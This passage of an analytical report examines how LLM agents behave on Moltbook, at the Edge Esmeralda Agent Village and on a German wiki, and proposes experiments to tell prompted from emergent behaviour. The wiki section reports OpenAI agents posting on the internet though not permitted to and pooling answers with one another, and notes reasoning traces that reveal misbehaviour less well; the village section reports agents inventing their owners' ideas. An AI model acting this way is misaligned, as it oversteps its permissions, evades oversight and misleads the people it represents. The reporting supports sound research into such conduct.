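All four agents, including the two instructed to express opinions, had lower contradiction rates than the control. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the changes in AGENTS.md. Another possible cause is the starting message, which directed these four agents to their operating rules but directed the control to a persona file with the line "You're allowed to disagree".

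### What the agents did together

Length, questions and contradictions are traits of individual agents. Oracle would probably have written short posts on an empty site too, but Wilson and colleagues didn't run any agents in isolation to check. Their experiment is good evidence that operators can shape what their agents write, but it provides little evidence about religions, conventions or other group patterns. It also doesn't explain the inertia that Li and colleagues found among Moltbook agents, because Wilson and colleagues didn't compare agents before and after contact.

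One exchange does show an agent responding to another's idea. In a thread about whether a memory changes each time an agent uses it, the GPT agent proposed that what lasts is the "retrieval path", and the Sonnet agent replied that this was a better account than its own. It is unclear whether the Sonnet agent used the idea elsewhere. The exchange also means the thirteen agents were not fully independent of one another.

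In February 2026, the website Failure First tested more directly whether an idea would spread. Its agent published nine posts in six Moltbook communities over two weeks and introduced the term "decorative constraints". The posts received no upvotes and 20 comments, 18 of them automated spam. Only one commenter picked up the term.

An invented term is as easy to trace as *isnad*. But nine posts from a new account are a small test on a site with thousands of posts a day, and few agents may have seen them. *Isnad* spread widely on the same site, so terms could catch on there, even if most did not.

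### Edits to Moltbook's instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied instructions on a much larger scale, but without running their own agents. Besides SKILL.md and heartbeat.md, their archived copies included rules.md, a later file that limits what agents may do. The table lists the six edits they examined. For the first five, they compared activity in the week before the edit with the week after.

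| Date | Edit | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day | None visible |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | In its first 24 hours, an agent may make three posts and 20 comments | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" community | Such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
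| 25 February | Arithmetic check on new posts, and looser advice on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | New visiting checklist | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agent behaviour is "downstream of three markdown files". They attribute posting volume, spam, the rarity of upvotes and the crowding of "general" to specific lines that the files contain or lack. They don't estimate how much of the behaviour the instructions explain, and several of the before-and-after comparisons are weaker than they look.

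The cryptocurrency rule is the clearest case. Promotional posts in "general" fell by 83%, but their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that other posts fell by 79%, from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day. If promotional posts had fallen at the same rate as other posts, there would have been about 5,100 a day after the edit instead of 4,167. The rule may account for that difference, but most of the fall seems to have had another cause.

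The limits on new agents came just before a surge of automated posts. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) recorded 371,085 posts on 9 February, the day after the edit. Many of the new agents that week may have joined only to mint cryptocurrency, which requires no comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues' own data also show site-wide comments dropping from a peak of 2.2 million a day to under 10,000 within about a week, so older agents stopped commenting too, unless the data are missing many comments. New agents still averaged 3.6 posts on their first day, above the supposed maximum of three, so the limit may not have worked as written.

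Posting had more than doubled after the edit of 25 February, so the fall after the new checklist in March could be the end of that surge rather than a response to the new instruction against posting out of habit. Gautam and colleagues found a median of 20,421 posts a day in March and April, below the late-February level. This is consistent with either a lasting effect of the checklist or a temporary surge.

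One part of the March edit counts against Zerhoudi and colleagues' view that agents reliably follow the checklist. The edit made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the original poster took part fell slightly, from 13.1% to 12.7%. They suggest that the change needed more time, but an agent that fetches the checklist every 30 minutes should start following it within the hour.

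They also count both server limits and written instructions as "hard constraints". If Moltbook's server rejects an agent's 21st comment, the number of comments falls whether or not the agent follows instructions, but an instruction not to promote cryptocurrency works only if agents comply. Evidence that server limits reduce activity therefore doesn't show that agents obey written instructions.

Researchers who run their own agents could test a change to Moltbook's checklist much more cleanly by saving both versions and randomly giving half their agents the old one. Both groups would see the same floods, outages and newcomers. Wilson and colleagues already gave their agents a checklist they had written themselves, so this would require little new software.

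### The experiment still needed

None of these studies varies persona, model and contact between agents together. A crossed design would run every persona on every model, with and without other agents, using several identical copies of each combination. It could show, for instance, whether Oracle would still write nine words on Opus. Wilson and colleagues' design can't show this because they changed one thing at a time.

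Researchers have run parts of this experiment in the laboratory. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), some agents saw only a topic and their persona, while others also saw five posts by their peers, ranked by likes. The ranked posts made the agents' vocabulary more alike, but the comparison can't separate the effect of reading the posts from the effect of ranking them.

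Zheng and colleagues independently varied whether agents talked to each other and whether they had a private brief. Over 30 rounds, the wording of agents' stated beliefs became more alike within groups that talked, but not among copies that wrote alone. In one scenario, the brief alone changed the drift in agents' personality answers by −0.43 and discussion alone changed it by +1.23. The two together changed it by +0.49, less than the sum of their separate effects (+0.80). In the other scenario, the combined effect was +0.65, more than the sum of the separate effects (+0.12). With three to eight runs per condition, these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that the effect of contact can depend on agents' instructions, so the two factors need to be tested together as well as separately.

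Repeating runs of a whole population also matters. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, ran the same world of 50 agents ten times from identical starting points. Of 37 measures of the network and its agents, 32 were stable across runs. Some pairs of agents also formed lasting ties in several runs, more often than their general sociability would predict. This held for only one of the tested combinations of model and persona collection. The stable results are not necessarily emergent, because every run began with the same 50 personas.

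Alisch and colleagues also swapped persona prompts or memories between agents. Either swap moved an agent's measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards that of the agent whose prompt or memories it received. The two effects overlap because an agent's persona influences the memories it writes. In a crossed experiment, all copies should therefore start with empty memories, so that any later differences in memory count as results.

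A small version could use two personas, two models, and contact or no contact, which makes eight combinations. Agents in the no-contact condition would read recorded posts, and their posts would go to a private copy of the site where nobody could answer. Every agent would start with the same neutral message. With ten copies of each combination, the experiment would need 80 agents.

The researchers could then calculate how much each source contributes to the variance in post length. If posts with one persona average 80 words more than posts with the other, each persona's average is 40 words from the midpoint, so persona contributes 40², or 1,600. If the models differ by 40 words and contact makes a difference of 20, they contribute 20² (400) and 10² (100). If combinations of these factors add 100 and differences between identical copies add 300, the total variance is 2,500, and persona accounts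 for 64% of it.

For a group pattern such as shared vocabulary, each observation has to be a whole population. Eighty populations of ten would require 800 agents, and most of the populations would need private copies of the site because Moltbook provides only one. The percentages below are invented to show what the results might look like.

| Source of variation | Post length | Shared vocabulary |
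|---|---|---|
| Persona | 64% | 1% |
| Model | 16% | 9% |
| Contact | 4% | 49% |
| Combinations of the three | 4% | 16% |
| Differences between identical copies or populations | 12% | 25% |

Results like these would mean that persona dominates post length but not shared vocabulary. Wilson and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence for the first two rows of the post-length column, but none for the others.

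A large effect of contact would not prove that a pattern was emergent. Mirror's persona file included the instruction to "use people's own words back at them". A population of Mirrors would probably develop a shared vocabulary only when its members talked to each other, but the copying would be prompted. If populations with a blank persona did the same, that instruction could not be the cause.

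## Agents that communicate outside agent-only networks

Moltbook's agents had instructions to post. In two cases from 2026, agents deployed for other work also ended up writing to each other. One group assisted residents of a temporary village in California, and the other looked up facts on the web for OpenAI.

### The Agent Village

Edge Esmeralda is a month-long gathering in Healdsburg, California, for people in technology, science, art and policy. In June 2026 its organiser, Edge City, and the Cosmos Institute, which funds AI projects, offered residents a personal agent. The standard agent ran on Hermes, open-source software comparable to OpenClaw, and had its own memory. Its owner talked to it through the messaging app Telegram. The onboarding slides, Edge Esmeralda's *Agent Village Experiment* (2026), introduced it as a guide that could check the calendar, sign its owner up for events,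 answer questions about bikes and the sauna, and find people with related interests. They do not mention a forum.

*We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, the organisers' own account, published by Cosmos Institute, reports that residents sent 4,866 recorded messages to 239 agents over four weeks.

Much of the contact between agents was part of the design. A service called Index Network gathered 505 wishes that residents had mentioned to their agents, from finding a cofounder to selling a spare bottle of milk, and identified 9,688 possible connections. The agents then negotiated on their owners' behalf, and could ask questions, demand evidence for a claim, or turn a proposal down. Residents received 572 suggested introductions and accepted 147 (about 26%), meaning that the two people began chatting. In its summary of *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), the Chinese technology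 site Huxiu (虎嗅网) credits the agents with 147 face-to-face meetings, but nobody has published a count of how many pairs met.

These negotiations were prompted, because the organisers set the agents up to negotiate and the owners supplied the subject matter. About twenty residents wrote their own rules for how their agents should bargain, without the organisers suggesting it. Other behaviour had little room to develop, since 82% of the 11,593 negotiation sessions ended within two exchanges.

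The agents sometimes spread a resident's idea further than the resident had. One resident told an agent that they would love to organise a trip to the coast. The agent mentioned this in one-to-one chats with other agents, and someone who heard about it from their own agent started a group for the trip. As with the party in Smallville, a person supplied the idea and the agents' conversations affected who heard about it.

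### Who started the charter

A resident called Oshyan created the forum, Agent Commons. By the end of the experiment it had 469 posts, in which agents introduced themselves, replied to each other and worked on what the Cosmos Institute calls a "living constitution". Averaged over all 239 agents, that is fewer than two posts each. There were about 25 negotiation sessions for every forum post.

Huxiu reports that the agents drafted this charter spontaneously, but the organisers do not claim this in their account. They also do not say who proposed the charter or what instructions the agents received for using the forum, so readers cannot tell whether the drafting was spontaneous.

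Agent Commons was not one of the three village services that came with every agent, so somebody had to connect the agents to it. Residents added tools by giving their agents skills, which are instruction files much like Moltbook's SKILL.md. If the Agent Commons skill invited agents to help write a constitution, then the platform suggested the charter. An owner could also have told an agent to propose one, or an agent could have come up with the idea after reading other agents' posts.

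Constitutions also came up elsewhere at the village. In Simocracy, another project there, residents used their agents to create 82 AI personas called Sims, and could give each Sim its own constitution. An agent that had just helped its owner with one might well have had it in memory when it reached the forum. An instruction file for agents at the event, which aromeoes published as *Edge Esmeralda 2026*, lists "Governance & Coordination" among the event's themes, though it is unclear how many agents used that file.

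The organisers had expected something like this. Before the event, Edge Esmeralda (2026) published a plan for a shared "agent plaza" where agents could "form groups, and develop conventions over time", and predicted that norms would appear within the first week. This expectation could affect the agents only if somebody passed it on to them. Many residents were interested in governance and could instruct their agents privately, so plenty of people might have done so.

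Simocracy had more tangible results than the charter. The Sims assessed 35 proposals, and software combined their assessments into ten decisions of $1,000 each. The money went to 3D-printer filament, a sauna and a hat made from recycled fishing nets, among other things. People designed the whole procedure, and the Sims worked from values their owners had helped write. One owner said their Sim "did vote pretty much how I would have." By contrast, the Cosmos Institute gives no example of the charter changing what an agent did.

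The forum also had at least one real argument. On 18 June an agent called PoolParty proposed packaging the forum's discussions as content to earn money. According to Huxiu, other agents objected that this would turn the community's conversations into a production line, and the dispute went on for several rounds. The objections depended on interaction only in the limited sense that they responded to another agent's post, as did the complaints about cryptocurrency spam on Moltbook. PoolParty's interest in revenue and the other agents' distaste for it may both have come from their owners.

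Asking the owners would help, but an agent's writing about its owner is poor evidence. One early tester found that their agent had invented a summary of them, and the organisers report that agents attributed made-up ideas to the people they represented. An agent could therefore present a proposal as its owner's wish when the owner had never thought of it.

### Two names on one account

On 13 June, a participant called FollowtheFlowers replied to another agent's proposal to work together, and one called Agent Plaza 03 then joined in. Huxiu reports that, according to the account records, both replies came from a single account, though they looked like two agents in conversation.

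There are at least three explanations. One agent may have written both replies under different names, in which case counting names would overstate the number of participants and the second reply added no independent opinion. Two agents may have shared an account, perhaps one that somebody had set up for testing, in which case counting names would give the right number and counting accounts would give too low a number. A person may also have written one or both replies. The name Agent Plaza 03 resembles the organisers' term for the shared space they had planned, which makes a test or shared account a little more likely, but this is a guess.

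This is one known case in 469 posts, and it may be the only one. But a few duplicates can matter a lot in a small forum. If five names support a rule in the charter and three oppose it, but one agent is behind three of the supporting names, the real split is three against three.

The experiment had 239 agents, but that figure doesn't show how many posted on the forum, let alone how many worked on the charter. Half a dozen active agents could have written most of it. To describe the charter as the work of a community, researchers would need to know how many separate agents contributed text and how many owners those agents had.

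### Messages on a public wiki

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues described agents that, unlike the village's, had no place made for them to talk, in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The researchers found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on a nearly abandoned German-language wiki about programming. The agents were working on a timed task in which they had to look up the answers to a series of questions, usually five. As far as the researchers could reconstruct the task, nothing in it called for talking to anyone. The agents used the wiki to ask each other for answers and pool their results, although they were not permitted to write on the internet.

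The agents' names were the first clue to who was running them. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. This is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can choose such a name and models sometimes misidentify their maker. collusion.wiki reports that internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and that the agents stopped editing the next day, apart from a brief return in July. The timing suggests that someone at the company had noticed and intervened.

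OpenAI then confirmed the connection in a statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents* reprints in full. The company wrote that "our agents wrote to several internet sites" and called the incident a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system did not do what people intended.

OpenAI didn't name the other sites. Volunteers have since found likely agent posts on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that the posts on most of these sites have not been traced to any company, so the agents' operators remain unknown.

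In the German wiki case, the company's statement confirms that OpenAI was the operator. It also makes it unlikely that anyone at OpenAI asked for the messages, although it is the company's own account and omits the task instructions. The statement does not explain why the agents started writing to each other. The agents' reasoning, the text a model writes while working out what to do, might have helped explain this, but OpenAI holds it and the researchers had only the posts.

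### A goal, a place to talk and a reason to use it

The wiki case is in some ways a better candidate for emergence than the village. People gave the wiki agents a goal, but the agents found a place to talk themselves, and no platform suggested topics or encouraged them to be sociable. In the village, people provided a forum, and the agents may or may not have thought of the charter themselves. An obvious objection is that the wiki agents were only doing their job, since they had to answer questions and other agents had answers.

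Behaviour can be emergent even when it serves an agent's instructions. The naming game's conventions were emergent, although matching letters helped each agent follow its instructions. Similarly, OpenAI prompted the agents to answer questions, but their exchange of answers could be emergent if their instructions didn't include it and it depended on agents reading each other's posts.

The two cases differ in what each agent stood to gain. In the naming game, a match rewarded both agents. On the wiki, an agent under time pressure had good reason to read other agents' answers, but less reason to spend time writing down its own. It may have expected help in return, left notes for its own later use, or acted on a general habit of being helpful, learned in training. The early posts were compatible with all three explanations. According to collusion.wiki, the agents began on 24 May with lists of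 useful links, which an agent could write without a reader in mind. They began addressing each other explicitly only around 16 June, when activity jumped.

The researchers were unsure whether the task was part of training or a test, which affects how the growth in June can be explained. During training, a model changes in response to its scores. If agents that used the wiki answered more questions correctly, training would have made later agents more likely to use it, even before they had read any messages, so the growth could be partly a learned habit. In a test, the model stays fixed, so the growth would need another cause, such as more agents running at once or new agents finding what earlier ones had left.

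OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by rerunning the task with a copy of the wiki that outsiders could not see or edit. The table lists four comparisons and what each could reveal.

| Comparison | Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, and a version without any wording about sharing or cooperation | Messages stop without that wording | The messages were prompted |
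| The model before and after training on such tasks | Messages are common only afterwards | The habit came from that training |
| One agent with an empty wiki | It still posts answers and questions | Posting does not depend on other agents |
| Groups that share a wiki, and groups whose members each have a private copy with old posts | Only groups that share a wiki develop common pages and habits | Those pages and habits are emergent |

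More than one of these results could occur together. A model might learn in training to leave notes wherever it can, and groups of agents running that model might then develop customs that no single agent had. The last comparison uses private copies of the wiki because an agent with an empty wiki would have nobody to answer. If an agent replies to old posts in its private copy, the tendency to reply is already in the model.

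OpenAI could also check the agents' reasoning to see whether they had read other agents' posts before writing their first, and whom they thought they were writing for. This would be useful but not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. Nolan reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of its newer model Astra considerably less revealing about possible misbehaviour.

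A few records might be enough to establish why an agent first proposed the village's charter: the post itself, the forum's instructions on that day, and whatever the agent's owner had recently told it. Edge Esmeralda planned to release an anonymised set of agent interactions by September 2026. Researchers could use such data to find the first post, but they could not determine its cause unless the data also included the instructions.

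The organisers hope to run the experiment again, comparing activities led by people, activities led by agents with human approval, and a mixture of the two. They could also set up several small forums and mention shared rules in the instructions for only half of them. If charters appeared only in that half, the mention of shared rules would explain them. If charters appeared in every forum, the mention would be unnecessary, but the agents' owners could still be responsible, so some forums would need agents without owners.
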